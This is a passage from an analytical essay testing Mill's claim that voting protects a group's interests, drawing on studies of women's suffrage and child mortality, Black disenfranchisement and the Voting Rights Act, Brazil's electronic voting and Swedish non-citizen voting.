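The figure of 40 units assumes, as probabilistic voting models do, that the ruler might win or lose anybody's vote. If group A voted as a bloc, the ruler could win with its 60 votes and ignore the other 40 voters. Mill's thinly spread working-class voters faced the same danger of being ignored.

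### When there is no time for everything

Money divides easily, but a minister's attention does not. A second invented example shows how much harm Mill's honest but busy rulers could do.

Suppose a minister has time to deal with only two of three problems this year. Late buses do 500 points of harm and a shortage of parking does 300, all of it to people with votes. Foul water on an estate does 2,000 points of harm to people without votes. The minister ranks the problems by how bad it would be to ignore them, counting each point of harm as 1 + a if it falls on voters and as a if it does not. If a is 0, the ranking reflects only the support the minister could lose among voters, and the water scores 0.

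When a is 0.1, the buses score 550, the parking 330 and the water 200. The minister deals with the buses and the parking and spends no time on the water, which is the worst problem. In the earlier example, the same good will brought group B a few units. Here it makes no difference until a passes about 0.18, when the water scores higher than the parking. If the people on the estate could vote, their water would score 2,200 and come first.

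With more staff, a minister would have time for three problems, including the water. The 100 units would still be scarce.

### Strikes, petitions, riots and emigration

People without votes can still make it risky for a ruler to ignore them. A strike stops work and costs employers money, but only if they cannot easily replace the strikers. Emigration puts pressure on a ruler who needs workers or taxpayers, though the old and the sick can seldom leave. A riot may frighten a government into meeting the rioters' demands, or into sending soldiers against them. A government can safely refuse a petition, like the Chartists' in 1842, unless the people who signed it might take further action.

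In the example of the 100 units, suppose group B could organise a strike that would hurt the ruler as much as losing the group's votes would. Group B would get 40 units that year. But strikers lose their wages and cannot stay out for ever. If group B could strike like this only one year in five, and the ruler went back to giving it 5.7 units in each of the other years, the group would average about 12.6 units a year.

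In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) built a theory on this difference between a concession and a lasting change to explain why the rich would give votes to people who were likely to tax them. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) listed the paper among the work for which the two economists shared that year's Nobel prize in economics.

In their model, a rich minority governs a poor majority. The poor can seize the country's wealth by revolting, though they would destroy part of it. A revolt would usually be hopeless, but occasionally, perhaps in a slump or after a lost war, it would succeed. The rich can then offer money, but the poor know that the payments will stop when the danger has passed, so if dangerous moments are rare, the promise is worth little to them. The vote is worth more because it lets the poor set taxes in quiet years too, and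 the rich grant it to avoid losing everything in a revolt.

This implies, surprisingly, that the rich are less likely to give the poor the vote if the poor can threaten revolt often, because frequent threats make the promise of money believable. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why nineteenth-century Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, built a welfare state without becoming a democracy. Germany is an imperfect example because all men over 25 could vote after 1870, although the parliament they elected could not appoint ministers and landlords controlled the voting in the countryside. Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) revised the paper's formal result in a correction, so the exact point at which the rich switch from offering money to granting the vote is less certain than the reasoning.

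For Britain, *Why did the West extend the franchise?* cites the unrest before each of the reform acts, including the Hyde Park riots of July 1866, a year before the second act. It also quotes Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the first reform bill in 1831: "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." Osborne (2024), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, argues that the paper misreads Grey's statements and makes errors in presenting the evidence.

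It is also hard to say how serious a threat had to be before Parliament would extend the vote. According to Econlib's *Vol. II, Parliamentary Reform, Speech 1*, MPs rejected a motion in July 1848 to give all householders the vote, in a year of revolutions on the Continent. A defender of the theory can reply that Britain's rulers did not feel threatened by then. That may well be right, but if the main sign of a serious threat is that Parliament gave way, the theory could fit almost any outcome.

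Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values, competition between parties for new supporters, and pressure from the middle class probably also contributed, especially when women gained the vote. Lizzeri and Persico (2004), in *Why did the elites extend the suffrage*, doubt that fear of revolution was enough to persuade the British elite. Treisman (2020), in *Democracy by Mistake*, puts more weight on rulers' blunders. Fear seems to have played some part in Britain, but the evidence does not show how large a part.

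The theory is still useful for asking when pressure could replace a vote. If the poor could revolt in every period, the most the rich could offer them would be worth exactly as much as democracy. But the rich would offer just enough to prevent a revolt, which is less than the poor could have voted themselves. So even a permanent threat only partly replaces a vote, and keeping it ready takes effort and carries risk. A trade union whose members are hard to replace may win almost as much on wages as a vote would, but it will find it harder to strike over every clause of a housing bill.

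Pressure also works best for people who already have some power. In his first chapter Mill grants some truth to the doctrine that whoever is strongest in society will end up governing it. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the poor are a majority, and their revolts always succeed when the moment is right. A small group that could never win a revolt cannot threaten one. In the model, giving the vote to so few people would not make the promises of the rich more believable, because the new voters still could not set the tax.

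## What changed in policy when women gained the vote

If Mill was right, governments should on average treat a group better once its members can vote. The United States is an unusually good place to test this, because its states gave women the vote at different times over half a century.

An unsigned article, *Clams or Children—Which?* (1910), describes how legislators behaved when nearly all their voters were men. In 1905 Indiana's Board of Health asked the state legislature for a law to prevent disease. One member replied that his constituents had asked him "over and over" to protect hogs from cholera, but never to protect women and children from preventable illness. The bill failed. In 1907 Congress spent $20,000 on a study of clams, whose shells pearl-button makers wanted, and in 1908 it refused $3,000 for an expert to study children. The article is campaign writing, and the Indiana member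 may simply have disliked the bill. But his excuse is what Mill would have expected from a busy politician, since the pig farmers could vote him out.

### Child deaths in the American states

Wyoming let women vote in 1869, when it was still a territory. Lott and Kenny (1999), in *Did Women's Suffrage Change the Size and Scope of Government?*, count 29 of the 48 states as having given women at least some voting rights before the Nineteenth Amendment extended them to the rest in 1920. Seven of the remaining 19 states approved the amendment, and the other 12 had to accept it.

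In *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History*, Miller (2008) used this uneven timing to ask whether women's votes saved children's lives. In American cities in 1900, about one child in five died before age five. Scientists had recently learned that bacteria caused many of these deaths. Parents could prevent some of them by boiling milk and washing their hands, but they needed to be taught to do so.

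Miller's method, difference-in-differences, compares the change over time in places that a reform affects with the change in places that it does not. Suppose child deaths fell by 12% in a state around the year women gained the vote, and by 4% over the same years in states where nothing had changed. The method would credit the vote with the other 8 points. In simplified form, Miller estimated

ln(d) = βv + state + year + state trend

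where d is the number of deaths in an age group in one state in one year, and v is 1 if women there could vote and 0 if they could not. The state term allows for lasting differences between states, and the year term for anything that struck the whole country at once. The trend lets each state improve at its own steady pace. What is left for β to pick up is a sudden break from that pace when women gained the vote, as a rough percentage.

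Deaths among children aged one to nineteen fell by 8–15%, for boys and girls alike. Miller estimates that this meant about 20,000 fewer child deaths a year nationwide. Adult deaths did not change, and deaths of babies under one did not clearly change. In an earlier draft, *Women's Preferences and Child Survival in American History*, Miller (2006) calculates that women's suffrage accounts for nearly a tenth of the fall in child mortality between 1900 and 1930, so most of that fall had other causes.

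The causes of death are the most persuasive part of the evidence. Diphtheria deaths fell by about 24%, meningitis deaths by 23%, and deaths from diarrhoea among children under two by 11%. Clean habits at home help to prevent all three. Deaths from cancer, heart disease, accidents and suicide, which no hygiene campaign would prevent, hardly changed. Growing prosperity would probably have reduced a wider range of deaths. Typhoid does not fit this pattern, because it spreads through dirty food and water but deaths from it did not measurably fall.

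The steps between the vote and the fall in deaths are harder to trace. According to Miller's *Online Data Appendix Supplement*, senators cast about a quarter more votes for progressive measures once women in their state could vote. House members' voting did not change, although they face the voters every two years and senators only every six. Lott and Kenny, who used a different measure, found that voting changed in both chambers.

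City spending on charities, hospitals and prisons rose by roughly half, and state spending on social services by more than a fifth. City spending on health and sanitation, the category closest to the hygiene campaigns, rose by only about 6%, and that estimate is uncertain. Some of the money for the campaigns probably came through state health boards, which Miller's figures include under social services. Health workers used this money to go door to door, teaching mothers about milk, water and food.

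### Other explanations for the fall in deaths

A general enthusiasm for reform probably doesn't explain why states both gave women the vote and cleaned up their milk. If it did, child deaths should already have been falling unusually fast before the suffrage law, but Miller found no sign of this in the six years beforehand. Deaths also didn't fall after failed suffrage referendums, which tended to happen where reformers were active too. The dates of the suffrage laws bore no clear relation to those of other reforms, such as child labour laws and prohibition.

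Miller also compared the states that chose women's suffrage with the twelve that had to accept it, and found no difference in child deaths. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the margin of error was about as large as the effect.

The First World War is harder to rule out as an explanation for the fall in child deaths. Earlier researchers had found that the share of women working outside farming predicted suffrage laws fairly consistently. Miller argued that this share rose too gradually to explain a sudden fall in deaths. But the war drew women into industry very quickly, and Arnsbarger (2023) links their war work to congressmen's votes for the Nineteenth Amendment. This work might therefore have helped women win the vote, while the wages helped mothers keep their children healthy. However, the fall in deaths lasted even though employers pushed many women out of these jobs when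 the soldiers came home, which counts against this explanation.

The war matters more because early death records are incomplete. Only ten states had reliable death statistics in 1900, and the western states that first gave women the vote mostly lacked them. Of the 20 states with figures for a full five years before women gained the vote, all but California made the change between 1917 and 1920. So although the reforms were spread over half a century, the evidence on deaths comes largely from four years that included a war and an influenza pandemic.

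When Miller left out the states where women gained the vote in 1920, the fall in deaths disappeared for boys aged five to nine but remained at about 10% for girls of the same age. A campaign about boiling milk is unlikely to have saved only girls, so the gap is probably due to chance, which is a reason not to rely on the exact percentages.

Econometricians have since found a problem with designs like Miller's. After 1920 women could vote in every state, so the method partly compares states where women gained the vote late with states where they had gained it earlier. Such comparisons can mislead if a reform's effect grows or fades with time. The problem is less worrying here because Miller found that the effect stayed fairly steady, although it may have faded after ten years for older children.

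Bhalotra, Clarke and colleagues (2023), in *Maternal Mortality and Women's Political Voice*, used Miller's suffrage dates and a newer method to study deaths in childbirth. These deaths had not fallen when women gained the vote, and doctors could do little about the infections that caused many of them until the first antibacterial drugs, the sulfa drugs, arrived in 1937. Maternal mortality was then 11% lower in the states that had adopted suffrage before 1920 than in the others, and six years later it was 26% lower. Bhalotra and colleagues checked that this result would hold even if trends in the two groups of states had already been diverging, within limits. They found no similar gap for pneumonia, which the drugs also treated.

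This is rare evidence of a gain to women themselves, but women could vote in every state by 1937, so the evidence is about how long they had been voting. Bhalotra and colleagues had no records of who received the drugs. They suggest that women in office may have helped, since women's share of Senate seats was 1.8 percentage points higher in early-suffrage states. That is about one extra woman among those states' 58 senators, which seems too few to explain much.

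Overall, Miller makes a good case that women's votes reduced child deaths. The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction.

### Spending and schools

Lott and Kenny used state budgets from 1870 to 1940 to study whether women's suffrage made government bigger. The share of adults who voted rose from 25% to 37% as soon as women could vote, and kept rising as more of them did. From this, Lott and Kenny estimated that state spending rose by 14% at once and by 21% after 25 years.

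They admit it is puzzling that total spending rose while spending on education, highways and social services, the three categories they could measure, did not clearly change. These made up only 41% of the total, so the extra money may have gone elsewhere, but it is odd to find that women's votes increased spending without finding where the money went.

The increase was also much larger in the twelve states that had suffrage imposed on them. In the other states, the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Lott and Kenny take this as proof that a general taste for reform did not cause both suffrage and the increase. But eight of the twelve states were in the South, so anything else that enlarged southern budgets in the 1920s could be mistaken for an effect of women's votes. Miller, who studied a shorter period, found no clear change in total state spending.

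Local governments provided most school funding, and state budgets do not include that money. Kose, Kuka and Shenhav (2018), in *Women's Suffrage and Children's Education*, therefore collected city records and found that school spending rose by 13.9% within five years of women gaining the vote. They then used later censuses to compare people who were 15 or younger when their state adopted suffrage with people who were older.

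Black children who grew up entirely under women's suffrage had about 0.9 more years of schooling, on top of an average of 5.2. White children in the South gained about a year, and those in the Northeast and West gained between 0.3 and 0.5 years. These are very large gains for a 14% rise in spending. Kose and colleagues calculate that the extra spending could explain most of the gains, but their estimate of how much schooling each dollar adds comes from a study of a later period. Southern schools were also changing fast in these decades for other reasons. Kose and colleagues allow for many of these, but they cannot rule out another change whose timing happened to match the suffrage dates.

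In Norway, by contrast, spending on schools and the number of teachers per pupil did not systematically change when a reform led more women to vote in local elections. All men could vote in these elections from 1901, but women had to meet a property or income test until parliament removed it in 1910. Falch, Strøm and Tovmo (2021), in *The effects of voting franchise extension on education policy*, compared places where this added many women to the electorate with places where it added few. Parliament imposed the same rule everywhere, so local politicians could not have timed the reform to suit themselves.

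Local councils could have spent more. A 1911 law capped their income tax at 10% but allowed exceptions, and 91% of the cities exceeded the cap the following year. Falch and colleagues point out that poorer voters pay less of the tax that funds a school, which makes them favour spending, but they also have more urgent uses for their money. These two effects may have cancelled out. Better-off women were also already voting, and may already have won what women as a group most wanted from the schools.

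Falch and colleagues studied only schools, so they cannot show that Norwegian councils ignored poor women. Councils might have given mothers the poor relief or doctors they wanted without hiring more teachers. *What Women Want*, a study of Switzerland, supports this caution because it found that women's suffrage changed what the government spent money on much more than how much it spent. Women were keener than men on public transport and the environment, and less keen on defence and farm subsidies. Mill's argument implies only that rulers will pay more attention to a group's interests once it can vote, and some groups may want smaller budgets.

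### The Sheppard-Towner Act

American campaigners for child health had some success before most women could vote. They formed a national association in 1909, and *Worms and Germs, Drink and Dementia* credits such efforts with the creation of a federal Children's Bureau in 1912. Congress told the bureau to "investigate and report" on children's welfare. The bureau could study why babies died, but it had little money to prevent those deaths.

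In 1921, a year after the Nineteenth Amendment, Congress passed the Sheppard-Towner Act, which gave the federal Children's Bureau more than a million dollars a year for five years. Over seven years the bureau's programme set up 2,978 permanent centres for pregnant women, held more than 183,000 health conferences and sent visitors to over three million homes. Congress let the programme end in 1929, having already cut the bureau's other funds. A proposed constitutional amendment against child labour also failed because too few states ratified it.

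A common explanation is that legislators feared women would vote as a bloc and then found that they did not. The historian Stanley Lemons, whom Miller quotes, wrote that the "principal force moving Congress was fear of being punished at the polls". Congress acted before anyone knew how women across the country would vote. Kose and colleagues found that senators who had been in office before suffrage became less likely to vote against progressive bills afterwards and more likely to abstain, as one would expect if they feared losing women's votes but had not changed their minds.

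Women were also worth courting because fewer of them were loyal to a party. Morgan-Collins (2018), in *The Electoral Impact of Newly Enfranchised Groups*, quotes the Republican suffragist Lillian Feickert, who said women were "for the Republican Party right, but not right or wrong". In Lindbeck and Weibull's model, parties make their best offers to voters with weak party loyalty.

The second half of the explanation is less accurate. Women at first voted at roughly half the rate of men, and those who voted split between the parties much as men did. But Morgan-Collins argues that the effect of women's votes doesn't show in party totals, because both parties contained progressives and conservatives. She compared counties with more and fewer women, before and after 1920. Conservative members of Congress lost votes in the counties with more women, but only where the suffrage movement had been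 very strong.

Counties with many women also differ in other ways from counties with few, and county totals don't show how individual women voted. Morgan-Collins therefore ran the same comparison in 14 settings where women's suffrage could not have had an effect, and found none.

Suffrage organisations kept files on which politicians were friends or foes, and told women how their representatives had voted. This matters for Ferejohn's model, in which voters dismiss a politician who serves them badly. A woman can feel that her floor is wet, but she doesn't know how her congressman voted on a health bill unless somebody tells her. Morgan-Collins's results suggest that a new vote is worth little to a ruler until someone organises the new voters, whereas the example of the 100 units treated every vote as worth the same.

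So in some states there was a bloc, and legislators had reason to fear it. Women's organisations gave up this electoral strategy after 1924, and the cuts came later. That timing fits the idea that Congress lost interest once the threat had gone, but it also fits a general turn against reform in the 1920s, and nobody has cleanly separated the two explanations. Child deaths did not rebound in the states, but that doesn't show that politicians stayed afraid, because mothers who had learned to boil milk could keep doing it after the clinics closed.

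New voters may also care about things their champions do not expect. Bühler and Sabet (2026), in *Female Enfranchisement and the Conservative Voting Gap*, studied German precincts that counted men's and women's ballots separately after the First World War. Although the Social Democrats had campaigned for women's suffrage and for poorer people, who included many women, women leaned towards the Catholic parties. Serving a group's material interests may therefore not win its votes if the group votes on religion.

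### Gains to people who still could not vote

Most of the gains that researchers have measured went to children, who could not vote before or after 1920. Women's votes protected these children on a large scale, which counts against the strongest reading of Mill's claim that each person is the "only safe guardian" of their own interests.

It mattered who could vote. Most of the Indiana legislator's constituents presumably had families, yet he said they asked him about hogs. Fathers surely cared whether their children lived, but mothers usually nursed the sick ones and may have known better what a visiting nurse could do. The vote gave them the means to make a legislator act on that knowledge. A child's survival was also among the mother's deepest interests, so better child health partly benefited the new voters themselves, as Mill would predict.

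There is less evidence about interests that women did not share with their children. Lott and Kenny report changes in alimony law that favoured women, but do not print the estimates. Researchers have good historical records of deaths and school budgets, but far fewer of what a wife could do about a violent husband. This difference in records may explain the imbalance in the evidence better than any difference in what women gained.

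Children had no power over the people who helped them. When women's organisations stopped punishing hostile congressmen, children could not punish them instead. They were better off than before but no more secure, and Mill had said that people without votes would lack security.

Black children in the South depended on voters with even less reason to look after them. Literacy tests, poll taxes and fear of violence kept most of their mothers from voting, so the new voters were nearly all white. Kose and colleagues found that when local school spending grew by 10%, spending on white schools grew by the same share, but spending on Black schools grew by only 5–6%. Carruthers and Wanamaker, in *Municipal Housekeeping*, attribute up to a third of the rise in school spending between 1920 and 1940 to the Nineteenth Amendment. White schools gained much more of that money than Black schools did, so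 women's suffrage increased the inequality between them.

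## What changed when poor, Black and foreign residents gained the vote

Black men in the southern United States gained the vote after the Civil War, and most had lost it by the early twentieth century. In 1965 the federal government forced the southern states to let Black men and women register. This history makes it possible to test Mill's argument both when people gain the vote and when they lose it.

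### Losing the vote in the American South

Black men voted in large numbers after the Civil War, while federal troops occupied the South. About three-quarters of eligible Black men in Louisiana and South Carolina voted in 1876. Black southerners served as sheriffs, county commissioners and legislators, and southern state governments took responsibility for public schools for the first time.

After the troops left, violence and fraud kept many Black men from the polls, but politicians still had some reason to compete for the votes of those who could get there. Between 1870 and 1910, eleven states largely ended this competition with new laws, chiefly poll taxes and literacy tests. A poll tax was no more than $2, but a sharecropper who rarely handled cash often had to pay it six to nine months before the election. In some states he also owed the tax for every earlier year he had lived there.

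In *Suffrage, Schooling, and Sorting in the Post-Bellum U.S. South*, Naidu (2012) compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of state borders between 1870 and 1920. These counties tend to have similar soil, crops and wages, and probably similar racial attitudes, but their states passed voting laws at different times. Each poll tax or literacy test reduced turnout by 8–22%, depending on the kind of election. The number of teachers per Black child fell by 10–23%, depending on the measure, while the number per white child did not clearly change.

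As a check, Naidu paired each border county with neighbours in its own state and pretended that the voting laws did not apply to them. The effects disappeared, as they should. But he had only 12 states and one set of figures every ten years, so he could not rule out that Black schools were already changing differently in different states. The estimated harm to Black schools also shrank and became harder to distinguish from chance when he allowed for the introduction of the secret ballot.

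Landowners seem to have benefited. Farmland values per acre rose by about 3.5% compared with the county across the border, although farm output did not clearly rise. The Black population fell by about 4% as people moved away. Using a model of the local economy, Naidu calculates that Black workers lost the equivalent of at least 15% of a year's income and that landowners gained 12%. Unlike the counts of teachers, these two figures depend on the model's assumptions.

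### Regaining the vote

By the 1950s, southern literacy tests had little to do with literacy. Ten of the 33 Black people who complained about registration at federal hearings in Alabama in 1958 had college degrees, and six of the ten had doctorates. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 abolished the tests in the seven southern states that used them. Between 1964 and 1968, Black registration rose from 34% to 57% in those states and from 60% to 71% in the other four southern states.

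Cascio and Washington (2012), in *Valuing the Vote*, asked whether state politicians then sent more money to places where Black people lived. Local governments in the South got more than a third of their revenue from their states, mostly for schools. In simplified form, Cascio and Washington estimated

growth in state aid = μB + θLB + state

where B is the percentage of a county's residents who were Black in 1960, and L is 1 if the state had used a literacy test and 0 if it had not. The state term removes anything that raised aid across a whole state. The number μ picks up any shift of aid towards counties with more Black residents that happened throughout the South, for example because of civil rights campaigns. What matters is θ, the extra shift in the states that had to give up their tests.

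For each percentage point of a county's population that was Black, aid per resident grew by an extra 0.43% over twenty years. The average county in these states was 29% Black, so its aid per resident grew by an extra 12% or so. Turnout in presidential elections grew by an extra 0.46% per percentage point. Aid therefore rose by nearly 1% for every 1% that the reform added to turnout, an elasticity of roughly 0.94 (0.43 divided by 0.46).

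Official figures do not record turnout by race, so some of the increase may have come from white people voting in protest. The result on aid also depends on giving populous counties more weight, and the effect is smaller and statistically insignificant when every county counts equally. Cascio and Washington reply that new voters have more power where there are more of them. This is a fair defence, but it means the result comes mainly from the larger counties.

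Some of the money reached Black children. Each extra dollar of state aid raised school spending by about 48 cents and lowered local taxes by 34 cents. Black pupils caught up with white pupils faster where the tests had ended, both in teachers per pupil and in the share of 16- and 17-year-olds in school. These comparisons between Black and white pupils exclude Alabama, Georgia, Louisiana and South Carolina.

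State politicians may have sent the extra aid to protect white pupils. White school boards had long taken money intended for Black pupils and spent it on white ones, so white pupils in heavily Black counties had the most to lose when the schools integrated. Cascio and Washington therefore repeated their main calculation without the four states where this motive was most likely. The estimate was about as large as before, though less precise.

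Aneja and Avenancio-León estimated that the Voting Rights Act narrowed the gap between Black and white earnings by about 6.5 percentage points, through public jobs and redistribution, according to Cantoni and colleagues. Wright (2020), in *Voting Rights, Deindustrialization, and Republican Ascendancy in the South*, argues that white southerners gained economically too.

### Motive or information

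A governor who spent more on Black schools after 1965 may have wanted Black people's votes. Or he may have learned from Black voters how bad the schools were, or he may have been a new governor who already knew and cared. Because all three explanations are possible, a study that finds only a rise in spending does not show whether rulers gained a reason to act or a better understanding of what people needed.

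The difference is easier to see when a group loses the vote, because officials still know what they knew before. Southern officials still knew that Black children needed teachers. In 1910, when North Carolina had already shut most Black men out of elections, its school superintendent, J. Y. Joyner, warned against talk of withdrawing Black residents' "meager educational opportunities". He said this would drive the best of them out of the state and cause "a complication of the labor problem". Joyner understood that Black families valued schools, but the danger he pointed to was that landowners and employers would lose their workers.

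This suggests that Black schools lost teachers mainly because politicians had less reason to provide them. But Black legislators had continued to press for better schools into the 1890s, and when they lost their seats, legislatures also lost some knowledge of what Black families needed. Many white officials were also openly hostile, unlike the kindly Parliament that Mill described. The episode is therefore stronger evidence that votes protect people from rulers who want to take things from them than from rulers who are merely busy.

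Many of the politicians who changed course after 1965 had already been in office for years. No southern state had a Black governor in this period. Around 1980, the Black share of lower-house seats in the former literacy-test states was only about 28% of the Black share of the population. George Wallace became governor of Alabama in 1963 promising segregation for ever. In his 1971 inaugural address he said that the state belonged to Black and white people alike, and he went on to court Black voters. He almost certainly knew that Alabama's Black schools were poor before he sought Black votes.

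Other white politicians kept giving segregationist speeches to white audiences while quietly providing services to Black neighbourhoods. This is easier for a governor, who can pave roads for both groups, than for a legislator, who has to vote for or against a civil rights bill.

Cantoni and colleagues report that Bernini and colleagues (2023) traced some of the economic gains from the act to the election of more Black officials. These officials probably brought knowledge and commitment, and their part in the gains is not evidence that white politicians feared losing.

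In 1957 and 1962, state aid followed the same pattern in both groups of states. The two groups began to diverge in 1967 and moved further apart in the 1970s. This timing is limited evidence of why they diverged, because both politicians who wanted Black votes and politicians who were slowly learning about Black schools might have taken that long to change their budgets.

The timing helps more in judging whether southern politicians were simply afraid of the federal government. Federal examiners did 96% of their registering in the first two years after the act, well before most of the shift in aid. But the Justice Department kept the power to veto changes to voting rules, and Cascio and Washington accept that it may be impossible to separate fear of Black voters from fear of federal intervention. Black southerners had held a constitutional right to vote for nearly a century, but it gave them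 little power until the federal government enforced it.

### Brazil's voting machines

In Brazil, millions of poor people went to the polls in the 1990s and cast votes that did not count. To vote for a state legislator, they had to write a candidate's name or five-digit number on a paper ballot with no pictures. In São Paulo, 1,265 candidates ran for the state legislature in 1998. Nearly a quarter of Brazilian adults could not read or write a simple note, and about a quarter of the votes were blank or invalid.

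The electoral authority then introduced machines with a keypad like a telephone's. When a voter entered a number, the machine displayed that candidate's photograph, or an error message if no candidate had that number. The authority mainly wanted to count votes faster, and the machine's chief designer called the fall in wasted votes "a surprise". The motive matters because a government that adopts a reform to help the poor may also be about to help them in other ways, which would make the effect of the reform itself harder to isolate.

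In 1998 Brazil did not have enough electronic voting machines for every municipality, so only those with more than 40,500 registered voters got them. Fujiwara compared municipalities just above and just below that line. The machines raised the share of votes that counted by about 12 percentage points, from 78% to 90%. The rise was about 15 points where illiteracy was high and 9 where it was low. Turnout did not change. The machines in effect enfranchised people who already had the right to vote but had been unable to cast a valid ballot.

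State governments make the spending decisions that Fujiwara wanted to study, so he also had to compare whole states. Suppose 80% of voters in one state live in municipalities above the line, and 20% in another. The first state gets most of its new effective voters in 1998, and the second gets most of them in 2002, when everyone uses the machines. If these voters affect health spending, it should grow faster in the first state after 1998 and faster in the second after 2002.

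Fujiwara found this pattern. Almost any other cause, such as growing prosperity in the cities, would have had to favour one kind of state and then switch to the other at just the right election to produce it. He estimates that the machines raised the share of state budgets spent on health by 3.4 percentage points, and raised health spending by 34% over eight years. Poorer Brazilians rely on public health care, while richer ones often pay for private care. The share of uneducated mothers who had more than seven prenatal visits rose by 7 percentage points, and the share of their babies born underweight fell by half a percentage point, or about 7% of the usual rate. He found no similar changes among educated mothers.

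Poor Brazilians could tell politicians what they needed as easily before 1998 as afterwards, and entering a five-digit number on a voting machine did not let them ask for prenatal care. Brazil is therefore unusually good evidence that poor people benefited more from having their votes counted than from being able to voice their needs. It does not show that sitting politicians changed their behavior, because the machines also helped left-wing parties, and new legislators may have wanted to spend more on health from the start.

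Compulsory voting may have a similar effect. According to Cantoni and colleagues, Fowler (2013) found that it brought more working-class people to the polls in Australia, and that welfare spending and the Labor Party's share of the vote both rose.

### Foreign residents in Sweden

In 1975 the Swedish parliament voted unanimously to let foreign citizens vote in local elections after three years' residence. The following year, more than 210,000 foreign citizens, or 3.5% of the electorate, could vote for the first time. Their share ranged from under 0.2% in some municipalities to almost 15% in others. As in Norway in 1910, councils could not choose when the reform took effect.

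Vernby (2013), in *Inclusion and Public Policy*, found that spending on education and social and family services rose substantially where non-citizens made up more than a negligible share of voters. Many of the foreign residents were children or adults under 40, so one would expect to see a response in schools and family services.

In *The redistributive effects of enfranchising non-citizens*, Iturbe-Ormaetxe, Sánchez-Pagés and Solano-García (2023) asked whether the effects of the same reform depended on how close the last election had been. They identified 56 municipalities where the new voters' share of the electorate was larger than the winning side's margin in 1973. One was Ale, where the left had won by 2.2 points and foreigners now made up 6.5% of voters. In Arvidsjaur, one of the other 220, the left had won by almost 36 points and the foreign share was 0.3%.

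Local income tax rose more where there were more foreign voters, but only in the 56 municipalities where those voters could have changed the result. There, an increase of one standard deviation in the share of foreign voters went with an extra tax rise of 0.19 percentage points, when the average rise was about one point.

This study comes closest of these to separating motive from information. If councillors had simply learned from foreign residents' votes what foreign families needed, councils with safe majorities should have learned it too. The effect seems to have depended on how much politicians needed the new voters' support to win. Councillors in close races may also have learned more, because they had a reason to ask.

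The tax rises probably did not come from a surge of support for the left, whose share of the vote fell slightly, from 47.3% to 46.9%. They probably did not come from the typical voter becoming much poorer either, since foreign residents' median pay was 93% of that of Swedes.

One reason for caution is that, in the year before the reform, taxes in the 56 municipalities may already have been rising faster where there were more foreigners, although that effect was about half as large and much less certain. Municipalities with many foreigners were also more likely to be among the 56. The results could look much the same if councils respond only when a group reaches a certain size, however safe their majorities. A tax rise also does not show who benefited from the money, although Vernby's findings suggest that foreign families got some of it.

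### Where a wider franchise changed little

Governments did not visibly respond to every new group of voters. In the decades before the Civil War, American states abolished the property and tax requirements that had kept some white men from voting. Bateman (2025), in *Democratization in the USA?*, found that turnout rose significantly, but that changes in who held office and in what state governments did were modest and often too small to distinguish from zero.

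Bateman's preferred explanation is that parties found new ways to organise and appeal to poorer white men without changing policy much. If so, the vote gave these men little protection. But they may also have wanted much the same things as the white men who could already vote, in which case rulers had neglected their interests less to begin with.

The rules about who can stand for office may matter as much as the rules about who can vote. *Enfranchisement, Political Participation, and Political Competition* (Cassan, Iyer and Mirza, 2025) summarises research by Corvalan, Querubin and Vicente, who found that government spending in the United States changed only when states altered the rules for candidates and fewer members of the elite reached the Senate. Poorer voters may have needed to elect different people, because threatening to vote out the old ones did not achieve enough.

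Britain's 1867 reform, which Mill debated as an MP, also had mixed results. *The political consequences of franchise extension* (Berlinski and Dewan, 2011) compared constituencies where the electorate grew by different amounts. It found that the new voters made elections more competitive and affected who stood as a candidate, but found no evidence that they increased support for the Liberals.

This finding concerns elections and leaves open whether policy changed. Both parties could have started to court working men, which would have improved the law without giving either party an electoral advantage over the other. A comparison between constituencies would also miss this improvement, because an Act of Parliament applies equally to places with many new voters and places with few. In 1870 Parliament did pass an education act that let local boards raise a tax for schools, much as Mill had predicted.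 But other things also changed in Britain between 1867 and 1870, and we can't observe what Parliament would have done without the reform.

India, which Mill had thought unready for self-government, widened its franchise twice in the twentieth century. A British act of 1935 lowered the property qualifications, and the share of the population that could vote rose from about 3% in 1926 to 12% in 1937. The constitution of 1950 gave the vote to all adults, who made up 48% of the population. Cassan and colleagues compared districts where the electorate grew by different amounts.

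Many newly eligible people did not vote, or else existing voters stopped voting. For every ten-percentage-point rise in the eligible share of a district's population, the share who voted rose by only about four points after the first reform and three after the second. Neither reform clearly increased the number of candidates per seat or made sitting members easier to defeat. After 1950, members may have become harder to defeat where the electorate grew most.

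Yet these districts got more primary education. After the 1935 reform, a ten-point rise in the share of people eligible to vote was associated with about 5% more spending on education. After 1950, more villages gained a primary school in districts where the electorate had grown more. The evidence for the first reform is thin because it covers four provinces, the estimate is only just distinguishable from chance, and the ministries that took office after the 1937 elections resigned in 1939.

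The politicians' response to new voters is puzzling because these voters had not made their seats visibly less safe. They may have acted early to prevent a challenge, as American congressmen seem to have done when they feared women's votes, or they may have wanted to build the schools anyway. When everyone gained the vote in 1950, the electorate grew most in the districts where the fewest people had qualified before, and these were presumably poor places with few schools. A government that wanted a school in every village would have built more of them in these districts even if it cared nothing for votes. Cassan and colleagues allow for differences in literacy and urbanisation, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

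Neither reform clearly changed health spending or the number of villages with a clinic or hospital. Cassan and colleagues suggest that both rich and poor Indians wanted protection from infectious diseases such as malaria, so governments already had a reason to provide it. In Brazil, where richer people could buy their own care, health spending rose sharply once poor people's votes counted.

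## Why some people with votes are still neglected

Many people who had the vote in 1861 got little protection from it. Mill complained that a large share of electors had no one in the House of Commons they had voted for. Everyone in Marylebone, in London, had to accept two nominees of the vestries, the local parish councils. In the large towns, each party's supporters united behind a dull candidate for fear of letting the other side in, so Mill even thought these towns might in some ways have been better represented if the minority had been unable to vote.

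A person's vote gives politicians a reason to look after her only if it might affect whether they win. It might have no effect if she belongs to a minority that always loses, if people like her seldom vote, or if everyone already knows which party she will support.

### Outvoted, absent or taken for granted

Politicians may still find it worth courting people who lost the last election, but not a minority that loses every time because voters divide by race or religion and rarely switch sides. A minority's representation also depends on where its members live. If they make up 30% of the voters in every constituency, they elect nobody, but if the same people were all the voters in three constituencies out of ten, they would elect 30% of the members.

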